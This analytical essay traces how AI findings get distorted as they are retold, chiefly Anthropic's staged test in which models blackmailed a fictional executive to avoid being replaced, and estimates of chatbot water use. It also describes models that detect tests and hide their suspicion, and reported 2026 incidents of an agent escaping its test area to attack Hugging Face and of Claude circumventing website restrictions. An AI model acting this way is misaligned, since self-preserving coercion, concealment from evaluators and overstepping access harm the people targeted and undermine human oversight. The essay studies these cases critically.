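If one email task in ten million puts an agent in a position like the one Anthropic staged, a 96% blackmail rate in that position means about one case per ten million tasks, compared with about one per ten thousand if such positions come up once in ten thousand tasks. Anthropic estimated the blackmail rate for one situation, but nobody has measured how often such situations arise, so the 96% is compatible with either frequency.

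The test was still worth running. Developers want a model to refuse blackmail in every situation, including strange ones, and one reliable counterexample proves that their training has not achieved this. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a LessWrong post, defends the study on similar grounds, arguing that the aim was to find out which conditions produce the behaviour, whether or not they are typical. The post proposes measuring how long skilled people need to elicit it. That would show how hard the behaviour is to produce on purpose, though it might still occur by accident in an office.

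### Anthropic's part in the strong reading

The title of the study contains "could", and the chart near the top has "simulated" in both its heading and its caption. These words limit the scope of the findings and appear where people look. But the researchers also wrote that the models "consistently chose harm over failure" and "calculated it as the optimal path". Out of context, these phrases sound like a description of how AI models generally behave.

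The chart probably caused some errors too. It shows only five models, all at 79% or more, and refers readers to a later chart for the others. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, wrote that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%. The LessWrong post has "all models showing >80% rates", which is wrong even for the five. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the 16 models, had a rate of 12% in a scenario that the researchers had adapted for it. Nolan was reporting the news and the LessWrong writer was defending the research, so their shared mistake is more likely to come from the chart than from either writer's interest. If Anthropic had put all 16 models in that first chart, fewer readers would have assumed that every model chose blackmail nearly every time.

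### In the news

Nolan's article appeared in Fortune on 23 June 2025, and its full headline says that leading models show "up to" a 96% blackmail rate when something threatens their goals or existence. The headline attributes the finding to Anthropic but leaves out the fictional firm and the lack of alternatives. The article mentions both, and quotes the researchers as having "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". It gives a fair account apart from the 79% and a line about models blackmailing "users", when the target was an invented executive.

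Shorter accounts of the experiment lost more detail. *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Tolerate You Threatening It* (2025), from the American radio station 97.5 WCOS, lists models from five companies and then reports that "this happened 96-percent of the time", which applies the highest rate for any model to all of them. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail and other misconduct together in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios", although the 96% was a share of runs of a single scenario. In May 2026, Fortune wrote that Claude had threatened blackmail "across 16 models", but nine of them came from other companies.

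A consumer-technology column on Fox News made the boldest addition. It describes the behaviour as "happening right under our noses", which nothing in the study supports, and in the next line invites readers to sign up for the columnist's newsletter.

### In an industry newsletter

*Good Models, Bad Choices* is the most complete of the retellings. It includes the mission, the threat, the closed-off alternatives, the rule for counting blackmail and the finding that the models did almost no harm when the researchers removed the threats. The Batch's editors then give their opinion under a separate heading. They write that the results reflect "corner cases rather than significant issues" because nobody had seen such behaviour in real use, and that the skill needed to elicit them is a sign of how safe current models are.

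The editors rightly labelled their opinion as opinion, but a lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety if the situation had hardly ever come up. In mid-2025 few companies gave a model its own email account, sensitive files and no supervision. The researchers drew a more cautious lesson from the same facts and warned against that combination of access and autonomy. DeepLearning.AI teaches people to build with these models, so a reassuring verdict suits its business, though the editors did put the alarming numbers first.

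### In Parliament

In a UK Parliament debate on 8 January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a speaker said that "in an experiment" an Anthropic system had tried to blackmail its managing engineer when told of its shutdown. The summary was fair but left out that the engineer was fictional and that the researchers had removed the system's other options. The speaker also called this "a glimpse of what losing control looks like". That interpretation is open to argument, since the researchers had built the scenario, were watching it, and never lost control of anything.

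Three weeks later the House of Lords debated an international moratorium on *superintelligent* AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. One speaker described the experiment without its limits, saying that "early experimental examples of super AI" had put their own survival first and threatened their programmers. lovkush's *A pause on superintelligent AI?* identifies the speaker as the Bishop of Hereford. Claude Opus 4 was a chatbot and coding model that companies could rent, and nobody at Anthropic called it superintelligent. By adding "super", the bishop presented a test of an existing product as evidence about the machines that the moratorium would ban. Church Times reports that he concluded by calling a moratorium "the only safe way forward".

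Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who opened the debate, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). ControlAI works to prevent human extinction by superintelligence, and its 2025 impact report takes credit for two Lords debates. A group that asks donors and lawmakers for support benefits from vivid examples and from claims about its own influence. None of this shows who wrote the bishop's sentence.

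### From a sceptic

David Sacks, a White House adviser on technology, dismissed the study about a year after it appeared. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers "had to iterate on the prompt over 200 times" to get a "headline-grabbing result". He also said that blackmail was the only logical outcome and that the model was in effect following instructions.

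Some of this is accurate. The LessWrong post, which defends the study, also mentions hundreds of iterations, and the researchers said they had closed off the alternatives. But Sacks left out that the models could have accepted replacement, which is what the developers wanted. The claim that the models were only following instructions also conflicts with another result. Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie* reports that when the researchers added written orders not to endanger people, blackmail became less common but did not stop.

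Sacks had a political quarrel with Anthropic. Pietsch (2025) reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, that in October 2025 he accused the company of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation and blamed it for a wave of state AI laws. Anthropic does benefit when policymakers think AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is careful. But the study was an odd choice of marketing, since Anthropic's own flagship model had the highest blackmail rate on the opening chart. The researchers also released their code, so rivals could check the unflattering results for their own models.

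The same Fox Business article also contains an exaggeration in the other direction. Betsy Atkins, who chairs an advisory board at Google Cloud, said every model had "burrowed into systems" without authorisation. But in the blackmail test, the models used email access that the researchers had given them.

### Blaming science fiction

In May 2026 Anthropic published an explanation of the blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) considered three possible causes: training meant to make the model behave well had accidentally encouraged bad behaviour, training for other skills had done so, or the safety training had gaps. It concluded that gaps were largely responsible. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chat, whereas the blackmail test gave a model control of tools such as email.

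They suggest that what the model learned in *pretraining* filled the gap. In this stage, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text before its developer teaches it how to behave. In their account, a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on that early training, so it treats the emails as the opening of a dramatic story and continues as an AI character in such a story would. It "most likely" learned what to expect of such characters from science fiction.

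The researchers had two kinds of evidence. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had slipped out of the role its safety training had taught it. When the researchers trained models on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with new stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was about blackmail.

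That supports the theory without proving it. Good stories might improve a model's behavior whatever made it misbehave, just as aspirin relieves headaches that weren't caused by a lack of aspirin. A direct test would compare models pretrained with and without stories of evil AI. Kutasov and colleagues mostly gave extra training to models already pretrained on such stories.

Anthropic dropped most of this caution in its own short announcement. The company wrote that it believed the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That sentence leaves out the gap in Anthropic's training. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) followed the announcement closely, and described the misalignment as "primarily" the result of such text. Its headline made a slightly stronger claim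 than Anthropic, whose claim was already stronger than its researchers'.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the version for general readers, states plainly that the later stages of training had failed to discourage the behaviour. The company was not hiding this, although blaming the internet is more comfortable for it than blaming its own training.

The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted the short version in *Self-fulfilling misalignment?* (2026) to support "a positive world view". The post's writer recalled suggesting the idea earlier and meeting mostly hostility. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, accepted some of the blame, according to Fortune's May article.

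### A perfect score

The general version also reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, with no blackmail. This is a large improvement on 96%, but the longer paper contains three reasons to interpret the result narrowly.

Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on staged dilemmas much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can stop misbehavior on the test without fixing the underlying problem, and they found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 4.5 or its successors on those scenarios, so their scores of zero are stronger evidence than the earlier models' zeros.

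Newer models may also recognise the test. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail study, so those models had not read about it. Later models may have. PCWorld's *Why is Claude always blackmailing people?* (2026) reports that recent Claude models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and can hide their suspicion. In the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real.

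A model that shows no blackmail in a limited number of runs may still blackmail at a low rate. With a true rate of 3%, a model would produce no cases in 100 runs about one time in 20. Kutasov and colleagues write that the 0% applies to their current set of tests and is "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

### Real incidents in 2026

Within weeks of Anthropic reporting the perfect scores, sceptics could no longer say that AI agents misbehaved only in staged tests. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent left its test area and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agent was out for a week before OpenAI realised, and by then the FBI already had a report of the attack, according to Fortune (2026). In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, told a US Senate subcommittee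 that the "Swarm" behind the attack numbered about a thousand.

Meta and Anthropic reported incidents of their own. Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026) describes a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders cited the three companies' disclosures and asked them to stop development. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described Claude working around restrictions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, the first model in Anthropic's run of perfect scores on the blackmail test, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

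The false tip does not contradict the perfect score, because the test never covered police websites. The attack on Hugging Face was not blackmail, so Sacks was right that nobody had seen the staged behaviour outside a test. But someone who took the 2025 study as a warning that agents with broad access may exceed the limits people set would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who treated it as a corner case.

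The staged test may have received more attention than the real attack. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, told Fortune she "could not believe" how far down the news she had to scroll to find the Hugging Face story. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one person's news feed and Berger wants urgent action on AI. But a story with an affair and a threatening email is easier to retell than one about a breach of a software company's servers.

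### Whether "blackmail" and "scheming" are the right words

Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025), about an earlier version of the test, described Claude Opus 4 as able to "scheme" and to "conceal intentions". Edwards (2025) objects to such language in *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, calling the results "design flaws dressed up as intentional guile". The Next Web (2026) similarly takes the May 2026 explanation to mean that the set-up matched a pattern in old stories and the model continued it, which it could do without having goals.

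Peter Salib, a law professor writing for LawAI in July 2025, takes the other side, arguing that the transcripts leave little doubt about *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" that separates a crime from an accident. He says the threat of replacement and the incentive it creates best explain what the models did, though he does not claim that the models have "true" intentions or experiences.

The evidence fits both accounts. Grok 3 Beta wrote in its reasoning that the plan was "risky and unethical" and then recommended it as possibly the most effective. This looks like deliberation, but a model continuing a story about a cornered AI would write the same thing. Removing the threats nearly eliminated the harmful behaviour, as Salib would expect, but it also removed the story's plot. The result with the changed names somewhat favours the story account, although it came from the sabotage test.

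The disagreement matters less for some words than for others. "Blackmail" names an act, a threat to reveal something unless the victim complies, and the researchers had a checkable rule for it. An executive who received such an email would be in the same trouble whatever went on inside the model. "Scheming" goes further by implying a hidden plan, which the emails alone cannot establish because a blackmailer makes the demand openly. The radio station's "feels threatened" and "will not tolerate" attribute emotions that nobody tested for. Anthropic's "calculated it as the optimal path" is closer to "scheming" than to "blackmail", and critics of the press coverage could fairly have started with that phrase.

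*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such wording affects readers by giving American volunteers seven or eight pages about AI in either human-like or neutral language. The human-like version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Across 718 readers, the human-like wording had little or no effect on views about losing control to AI, job replacement or safety testing. Another 97 people read articles that warned of catastrophe, and their views shifted substantially.

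The volunteers read for only one session, and the researchers do not rule out that years of such language could have an effect. The human-like phrases were also milder than "blackmail". Despite these limits, the experiment suggests that what a text reports about AI affects readers more than whether its verbs make AI sound human. If so, a journalist who writes that a model "chose" blackmail, but explains that the test was staged to leave it no other option, does less harm than one who uses a neutral verb and doesn't mention the staging.

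## Water use per chatbot question

Many people believe the best-known environmental claim about AI, that every question to a chatbot uses a bottle of water. The claim began as an estimate that one 500 ml bottle would cover 10 to 50 answers, with most of the water evaporating at power stations rather than in data centres. As the estimate spread, it lost its conditions and the amount of water per answer increased, whereas the 96% figure in the blackmail study lost only its conditions.

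### Ten to fifty answers per bottle

Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water. Power stations also consume water to generate the electricity. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*, estimated both amounts for GPT-3, the OpenAI model whose later versions ran the first ChatGPT.

They assumed a question of up to 800 words and an answer of 150 to 300 words. OpenAI had written that GPT-3 needed about 0.4 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to produce 100 pages, or 0.004 kWh a page, and the researchers used 0.004 kWh as the server energy for one request. They then applied a formula:

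water per request = e × (c + PUE × g)

Here e is the server energy, c is the water that evaporates at the data centre per kWh, and g is the water that power stations use up per kWh. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, is the site's total electricity divided by what the servers use. For Microsoft's average US data centre, c was 0.55 litres and PUE was 1.17, and g for the US was 3.142 litres.

- Cooling: 0.004 × 0.55 = 0.0022 litres, or 2.2 ml
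- Power generation: 0.004 × 1.17 × 3.142 = 0.0147 litres, or 14.7 ml

That makes 16.9 ml per request, or about 30 requests per bottle, and 87% of the water goes to power generation. A bottle covers about 10 requests in Washington state and 70 in Ireland, so the "10-50" in the researchers' summary leaves out the places in their table that use the least water. Washington's figure is low because the state gets much of its electricity from dams, and the method counts water that evaporates from their reservoirs.

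Li and colleagues thought their estimate was conservative. In other researchers' tests, a model of about GPT-3's size used four times as much energy per request.

### From fifty answers to one email

The first changes came from the researchers themselves. In April 2023, Shaolei Ren, the computer engineer at the University of California, Riverside who led the work, told Syed (2023), in *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology*, that a bottle of water covered 20 to 50 questions and answers. By September the range was 5 to 50, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2023), which explained that the figure varied with the season and the servers' location and included indirect water use. The Tom's Hardware headline *Just Five ChatGPT Queries Can Use 16oz of Water, Say Researchers* gave only the end of the range with the highest water use per question. The word "can" makes the headline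 accurate, but it would have been equally accurate with fifty queries.

A year later the Washington Post published a much larger figure. For *A Bottle of Water Per Email*, Verma and Tan (2024) worked with the Riverside researchers and calculated that OpenAI's newer GPT-4 used 519 ml of water for one 100-word email. Crouse (2024), in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle*, wrote that the Post based its reporting on the paper by Li and colleagues. That paper contains the method but no figure for GPT-4.

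The Post's figure differed from the paper's because it was based on 140 watt-hours (Wh) of energy per email, 35 times the paper's 4 Wh. Multiplying 140 Wh by the paper's average US rates of water use for cooling and power generation gives 517 ml, almost exactly the Post's number. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, hauntsaninja found that 140 Wh was 175 times OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3, which works out at 0.8 Wh for 100 words.

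Ren did not publish how he derived his estimate. Andy Masley, who blogs about AI and the environment and runs an organisation in Washington, DC, for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), tried to reconstruct the derivation in *I might have found the specific way*. Ren had said on a podcast that he scaled up from smaller models. GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about 26 times as many as a smaller model Ren had studied. If the smaller model used 5 Wh per email, GPT-4 would use about 130 Wh. But GPT-4 was also rumoured to use only a fraction of its parameters for each word, and the 5 Wh figure came from laboratory tests that were much less efficient than commercial systems. Masley concluded that the estimate was 50 to 250 times too high.

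This reconstruction rests on podcast remarks and leaks, and Masley admits that the errors he multiplies together are not fully independent. A simpler check is more convincing. A server of the kind that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so using 140 Wh would take the whole machine 50 seconds, but these machines answer many people at once.

Masley told the Carnegie Endowment (2026) that Ren "no longer agrees with the statistic at all". Ren now estimates about 15 ml for an average chatbot answer, including power generation, though he remains more worried than Masley about AI's total water use. The old figure still circulates. Masley found it in Newsweek in February 2026 and earlier on the fact-checking site Snopes.

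### Five drops

In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the average ChatGPT query used 0.34 Wh of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 ml) of water, "roughly one fifteenth of a teaspoon" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He did not define an average query or say what the water figure covered. The two figures imply 0.95 litres per kWh. Average US power generation alone uses more than three litres per kWh, so the water figure almost certainly covers only data centre cooling.

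Google published its method two months later in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025). The researchers measured the electricity used by the machines that served the Gemini chatbot, including idle ones, and divided it by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh of electricity and 0.26 ml of water, or about five drops.

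Elsworth and colleagues' estimate of 0.26 ml per Gemini question counts only cooling water. It leaves out training the models, networks outside Google and users' own devices. The *measurement boundary*, meaning what a study counts, also differs between carbon and water. The paper includes the carbon dioxide that power stations emit to run Gemini, but not the water those stations use. It nevertheless describes 0.26 ml as "orders of magnitude less than previous estimates" of 45 to 50 ml, which did include power generation. The 50 ml was also the top of Li and colleagues' range. Their figure for cooling alone was 2.2 ml, about eight times Google's.

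Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small share of prompts uses a disproportionate amount of energy, which would pull up the mean. The median suits a typical question, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would understate Google's total.

PC Gamer quoted Ren as saying of the missing indirect water, "They're just hiding the critical information." "Hiding" is too strong, because the paper states that its water figure is for cooling in data centres. But the abstract gives the five-drop figure without that condition, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, put it near the top of the company's announcement. PC Gamer mistakenly described Ren as one of the authors named in the study. Google's researchers had cited his paper, but he had no part in theirs.

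### The same question under two boundaries

The water use of Google's median question can be counted both ways. Litres per kWh are the same as millilitres per Wh, so no conversion is needed. The cooling rate is Google's own and applies to the 0.22 Wh that the computers use, excluding the building's overhead. The two rates for power generation are US averages that Li and colleagues cite from different sources.

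| What is counted | Calculation | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling only | 0.22 × 1.15 | 0.25 ml |
| Power generation, lower rate | 0.24 × 3.14 | 0.75 ml |
| Power generation, higher rate | 0.24 × 4.35 | 1.04 ml |
| Cooling and power generation | Sum | 1.0 to 1.3 ml |

Google calculated its 0.26 ml figure from unrounded inputs. A bottle covers about 1,900 questions under the narrow boundary and 400 to 500 under the wide one, and both counts are correct.

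The Post's figure of 519 ml is about 2,000 times Google's 0.26 ml, mostly because its figure for energy per answer is about 580 times higher (140 Wh against 0.24 Wh). The difference in boundary accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.4.

Experts disagree about whether power-station water belongs in the total. Li and colleagues argue that companies should report this water because they already report the carbon from the electricity they buy. They cite a US government laboratory's report that calls it part of the "true water cost" of data centres. Jonathan Koomey, who co-wrote that report, told WIRED (2025) that he is increasingly convinced it should not count, because people rarely count it for other industries. Masley adds that about half of the water attributed to US electricity evaporates from reservoirs that would exist anyway. That is a good reason to report reservoir evaporation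 separately, but not to leave out the water that gas, coal and nuclear plants evaporate to meet demand for more power.

Counting only the water used on site can bring the figure down to zero. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), researchers who trained language models in a data centre without evaporative cooling reported using no water on site; all of their water went to generating electricity. They point out that public debate tends to blame AI for the effects of choices about cooling and power.

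### The best current estimates

The figures that include power generation still vary widely. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, contrasts Google's 0.26 ml with the 45 ml that the French company Mistral reported for a 400-token answer (a token is a word or part of one). Mistral's figure includes indirect water. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives a range from under 4 ml to more than 200 ml, depending on the system.

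| Who produced it | What it describes | Power generation included? | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | No | 0.26 ml |
| Altman | "Average" ChatGPT query, 2025 | Almost certainly not | 0.32 ml |
| Calculated above from Google's data | The same Gemini prompt | Yes | 1.0 to 1.3 ml |
| Ren | Average chatbot answer | Yes | About 15 ml |
| Mistral | 400-token answer | Yes | 45 ml |

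The best estimate for a short text question is probably 1 to 2 ml of water, including the water used to generate the power. Google's energy figure comes from measurements of its own machines and is close to Altman's 0.34 Wh and to the 0.3 Wh that Epoch AI estimated independently for ChatGPT. Google has an interest in a low number, and outsiders cannot check its measurements. Ren's 15 ml implies about 4 Wh per answer, which is plausible for long answers or less efficient systems. None of these figures covers an AI agent that works for hours on one request.

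In *Estimating data center water use*, Masanet (2026) reviewed 31 studies and found that the methods researchers chose in US studies could lead to national estimates about 24 times apart. The number of English-language news stories mentioning data centres and water rose from around 8,000 in 2021 to more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026.

The choice of comparison can make the same amount of water seem large or small. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would evaporate 1.3 to 1.6 billion litres in 2025, equal to the drinking needs of almost 1.2 million people. But people drink only about three litres a day and use far more to wash, cook and flush. At 180 litres a day, the average Masley gives for Chile, the same water would supply 20,000 to 24,000 people.

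Defenders of AI often compare its water use with that of beef, since a burger takes more than 400 gallons (about 1,500 litres) to produce. Ren objected in 2023 that such figures cover the whole life cycle, including rain that falls on crops, while his own left out chip manufacturing. His "gut feeling" was that counting chips and servers might raise the total tenfold or more. Even at ten times the original 16.9 ml per question, a burger would take as much water as about 9,000 questions.

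### A thousand times a town's water

The journalist Karen Hao made a much larger mistake in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book about OpenAI. She wrote that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 residents.

The notes at the back of the book contained enough information to catch the error. The company had told the Chilean authorities that the site could use 169 litres of drinking water a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. Hao gave the residents' use as 5,097,946 litres a year. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, divided the residents' figure by the population and got about 0.2 litres per person per day, less than people need to drink to survive. He suspected that someone had confused litres with cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger.

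Hao and a Chilean collaborator investigated and found that Masley was right, because a government document had labelled cubic metres as litres. Hao (2025) published the corrected calculation in December: 5.33 billion litres divided by 5.10 billion is 1.045. She now writes that the data centre "could use more water than the entire population of Cerrillos". She thanked Masley and took full responsibility for not checking the numbers against common sense.

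Masley's headline claim was that the book was off by a larger factor, 4,500. The wrong unit accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the remaining factor of 4.5 comes from a judgement. Because 169 litres a second was the maximum, Masley assumed that the site would use about a fifth of it, as a Google site in Oregon with a similar permit does. Hao did not reduce the figure, since the site did not exist and companies can ask for more later, as Amazon did when it applied to raise the limit at three Spanish data centres by 48%. Both positions are reasonable, provided the reader knows that the figure is a maximum. Masley also compared the site with a water system that serves some 650,000 people and got 3%. At the maximum it would be about 10%.

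Hao corrected a second passage, which had said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. Li and colleagues had given that figure for *withdrawal*, meaning all the water taken from a source, including what goes back. They estimated *consumption*, the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates, at about a tenth as much. Their abstract has only the withdrawal figure. Masley also got a number from the same paper wrong, when he took a projection for all US data centres in 2028 as the cooling water for AI worldwide in 2027. The correct figure is lower and would have strengthened his case.

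### One question and one town

The demand a data centre places on a town's water supply depends on the site's size and cooling. Servers that draw 100 megawatts, cooled at Google's average rate of 1.15 litres per kWh, would need 100,000 × 24 × 1.15 = 2.76 million litres a day, as much as about 15,000 people use at 180 litres each. That is about 2% of what residents use in a system that serves 650,000 people, but about three-quarters in a town of 20,000. If engineers halve the water used per question and customers ask twice as many questions, the site's demand stays the same.

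Google's boundary is right for this purpose, because water that evaporates at a distant power station does not come out of the town's supply. But water per question is the wrong measure. Google's data centre in The Dalles, Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water, Ren told Syed. WIRED reports that the city spent months in a legal battle with a newspaper to withhold Google's water use as a trade secret.

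Demand also peaks on hot days, when supplies may be lowest. Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that data centres' water use is not a nationwide crisis but would be "a big problem" in places already short of water. In *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, Masley concedes that individual data centres can sometimes stress local systems, as other industries do, which is a much milder claim than the title. In Chile, Google dropped the Cerrillos project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer.

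The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) describes an estimate by Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici of Harvard that 472 large US data centres use about 300 billion litres of water a year, roughly three-quarters of it through electricity generation. These sites also do a lot of computing unrelated to AI.

### Campaigns, lobbying and the votes of November 2026

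Both sides in disputes over data centres chose the figures that helped them, as the propagandist does in the selective-sharing model. NYPAN, an American campaign group, reposted the Washington Post article on a page that also invited readers to join and donate. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups warned Congress that AI and data centres threatened the country's "water security". The National Wildlife Federation's *Data Centers, Water, and the Strain on Local Resources* (2026) makes the more defensible argument that data centres put pressure on local water systems in dry regions.

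The co-chairs of a new industry group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition, wrote in a November 2025 opinion article for Fox News that water use was minimal and "less than America's golf courses". That is probably true. By WIRED's figures, 16,000 courses at the low end of their range would use around 2.2 trillion litres a year, about seven times the Harvard estimate for data centres. But a national total doesn't show how a data centre affects a particular town's water supply. Google's most water-intensive site, in Iowa, consumed about 2.7 million gallons a day in 2024, more than even the golf courses that use the most water. One co-chair, the former Arizona senator Kyrsten Sinema, was promoting a data centre in Arizona, where residents had raised concerns about water.

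On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) also cites Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in favour of data centres. The day after the vote, Food & Water Action announced in *Elections Across U.S. Are Clear Rebuke of Unchecked AI Data Center Buildout* (2026) that voters had rejected President Trump's "Big Tech, Big Oil, Pro-Polluter Agenda". The campaign group had argued since at least August that candidates ignored the issue "at their own peril", in the words of DiFelice's *How the Data Center Resistance Is Shaping the Midterms* (2026).

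The local results were lopsided, but they support a narrower claim than the group's headline. The measures concerned construction in particular places, and places with organised opposition were probably more likely to hold a vote. Canary Media's *Voters gave a big middle finger to data centers* (2026) reports that Democrats who had campaigned on reining in data centres also swept races for Congress and governor. This gives the broader claim some support, though people choose candidates for many reasons.

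The voting results also don't show how many voters had water in mind, let alone the bottle comparison. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, names electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion as the main concerns. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility costs and pollution. However, Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) lists limits on energy and water use among the proposed measures.

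Those two limits conflict. Wittenberg and Skibell (2026) explain in *AI's no-win choice* that companies can cool the newest chips with millions of gallons of water or with huge amounts of electricity, and that residents have opposed both. A company that switches to dry cooling can truthfully advertise that its site uses almost no water, while its neighbours worry about their electricity bills and a power station elsewhere evaporates more water to power the fans.

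## What the cases share and where they differ

The findings about company pilots, METR's graph, coding tools, exposed jobs, blackmail and water reached the public through different people, but they often changed in the same ways. The table gives the main change in each case and its effect on how AI looks.

| Source document | Intermediaries | Their interest | Main change | AI looks | Where it entered | Correction |
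|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The GenAI Divide* | Fortune's newsletter, then vendors and consultancies | Readers; clients | Organisations without a successful custom tool became pilots that failed | Less useful | The report's own summary | Several critics, but the figure was still in use in November 2026 |
| METR's time-horizon paper | Essayists, news sites, forecasters | Readers; support for a cause | Length of task at 50% success became how long AI works alone, or what it does reliably | More capable | Retellings | METR's list of misreadings |
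| The Copilot trial and METR's coding trial | GitHub; news sites and sceptics | Sales; readers | One toy task, and 16 developers on familiar code, became programming in general | More useful, then less useful | Mostly retellings | METR's 2026 update, which people misread in both directions |
| Goldman Sachs's and Microsoft's exposure studies | News and human-resources sites | Readers | Work that AI could do or help with became jobs lost | More threatening | Partly Goldman's summary; for Microsoft, headlines | Microsoft objected and revised its paper; Windows Central kept its headline |
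| Anthropic's blackmail test | News outlets, a bishop, a White House adviser | Readers; a moratorium; a quarrel with Anthropic | The top rate in one staged scenario became how AI models behave | More dangerous, or less so in the adviser's version | Partly Anthropic's opening chart and wording | None known |
| Li and colleagues' water estimate | Washington Post, campaign groups | Readers; members and donations | 10 to 50 answers per bottle became one email per bottle | More wasteful | The lead researcher's later estimates | Ren no longer stands by it, according to Masley; it still circulates |

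The quoted water figure grew, but in the other five cases people quoted the number correctly (95%, seven months, 19%, 300 million and 96%) and changed the words around it. A fact-checker who looked up only the number in those cases would have found nothing wrong.

In every case except METR's graph, the researchers had also stated their own claim less carefully somewhere, as when Goldman Sachs labelled a chart "Likely Replacement". Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, looked for this pattern across academic fields. Thelwall had GPT-OSS 120B, an OpenAI model, rate how strongly each paper stated its main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claim tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusion than in the discussion. A model's ratings are a rough measure,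 but these are consistent with the spin that Yavchitz and colleagues found in the abstracts of medical trials.

All six cases were chosen because they are known failures, so they can show how a finding changes but not how often this happens. Many AI findings may reach newsletters intact, and critics have nothing to write about when a retelling is accurate. To estimate a rate, researchers would have to sample as the Cardiff group did and count accurate retellings too. Within each case, the retellings that critics collect are also probably worse than average.

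### Seven recurring changes

A full statement of a finding has several parts, and an intermediary can drop or replace any one of them without changing the rest. For the blackmail test, a full statement would be roughly that in mid-2025, in one staged scenario that closed off the model's other options, Claude Opus 4 threatened blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, which implies a rate of about 90% to 98% for that scenario.

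| Change | Part of the finding affected | In the source document | In a retelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | The group that a percentage is a share of | 5% of organisations had a custom tool in successful use | 95% of pilots fail |
| Dropped scope condition | The people, tasks or circumstances | 16 experienced developers were slower on projects they knew | AI slows developers down |
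| Lost uncertainty | The range around the number | A horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Redefined unit | What the number counts | How long skilled people need for a task | How long an AI can keep working alone |
| Possibility turned into prediction | Whether it has happened or only could | Occupations in which Copilot could help | 40 job roles that AI "threatens to eliminate" |
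| Test turned into incident | Whether researchers staged it | An invented firm and an invented executive | "Happening right under our noses" |
| Old result given as current | The date | A trial of the tools of early 2025 | Research from February 2026 |

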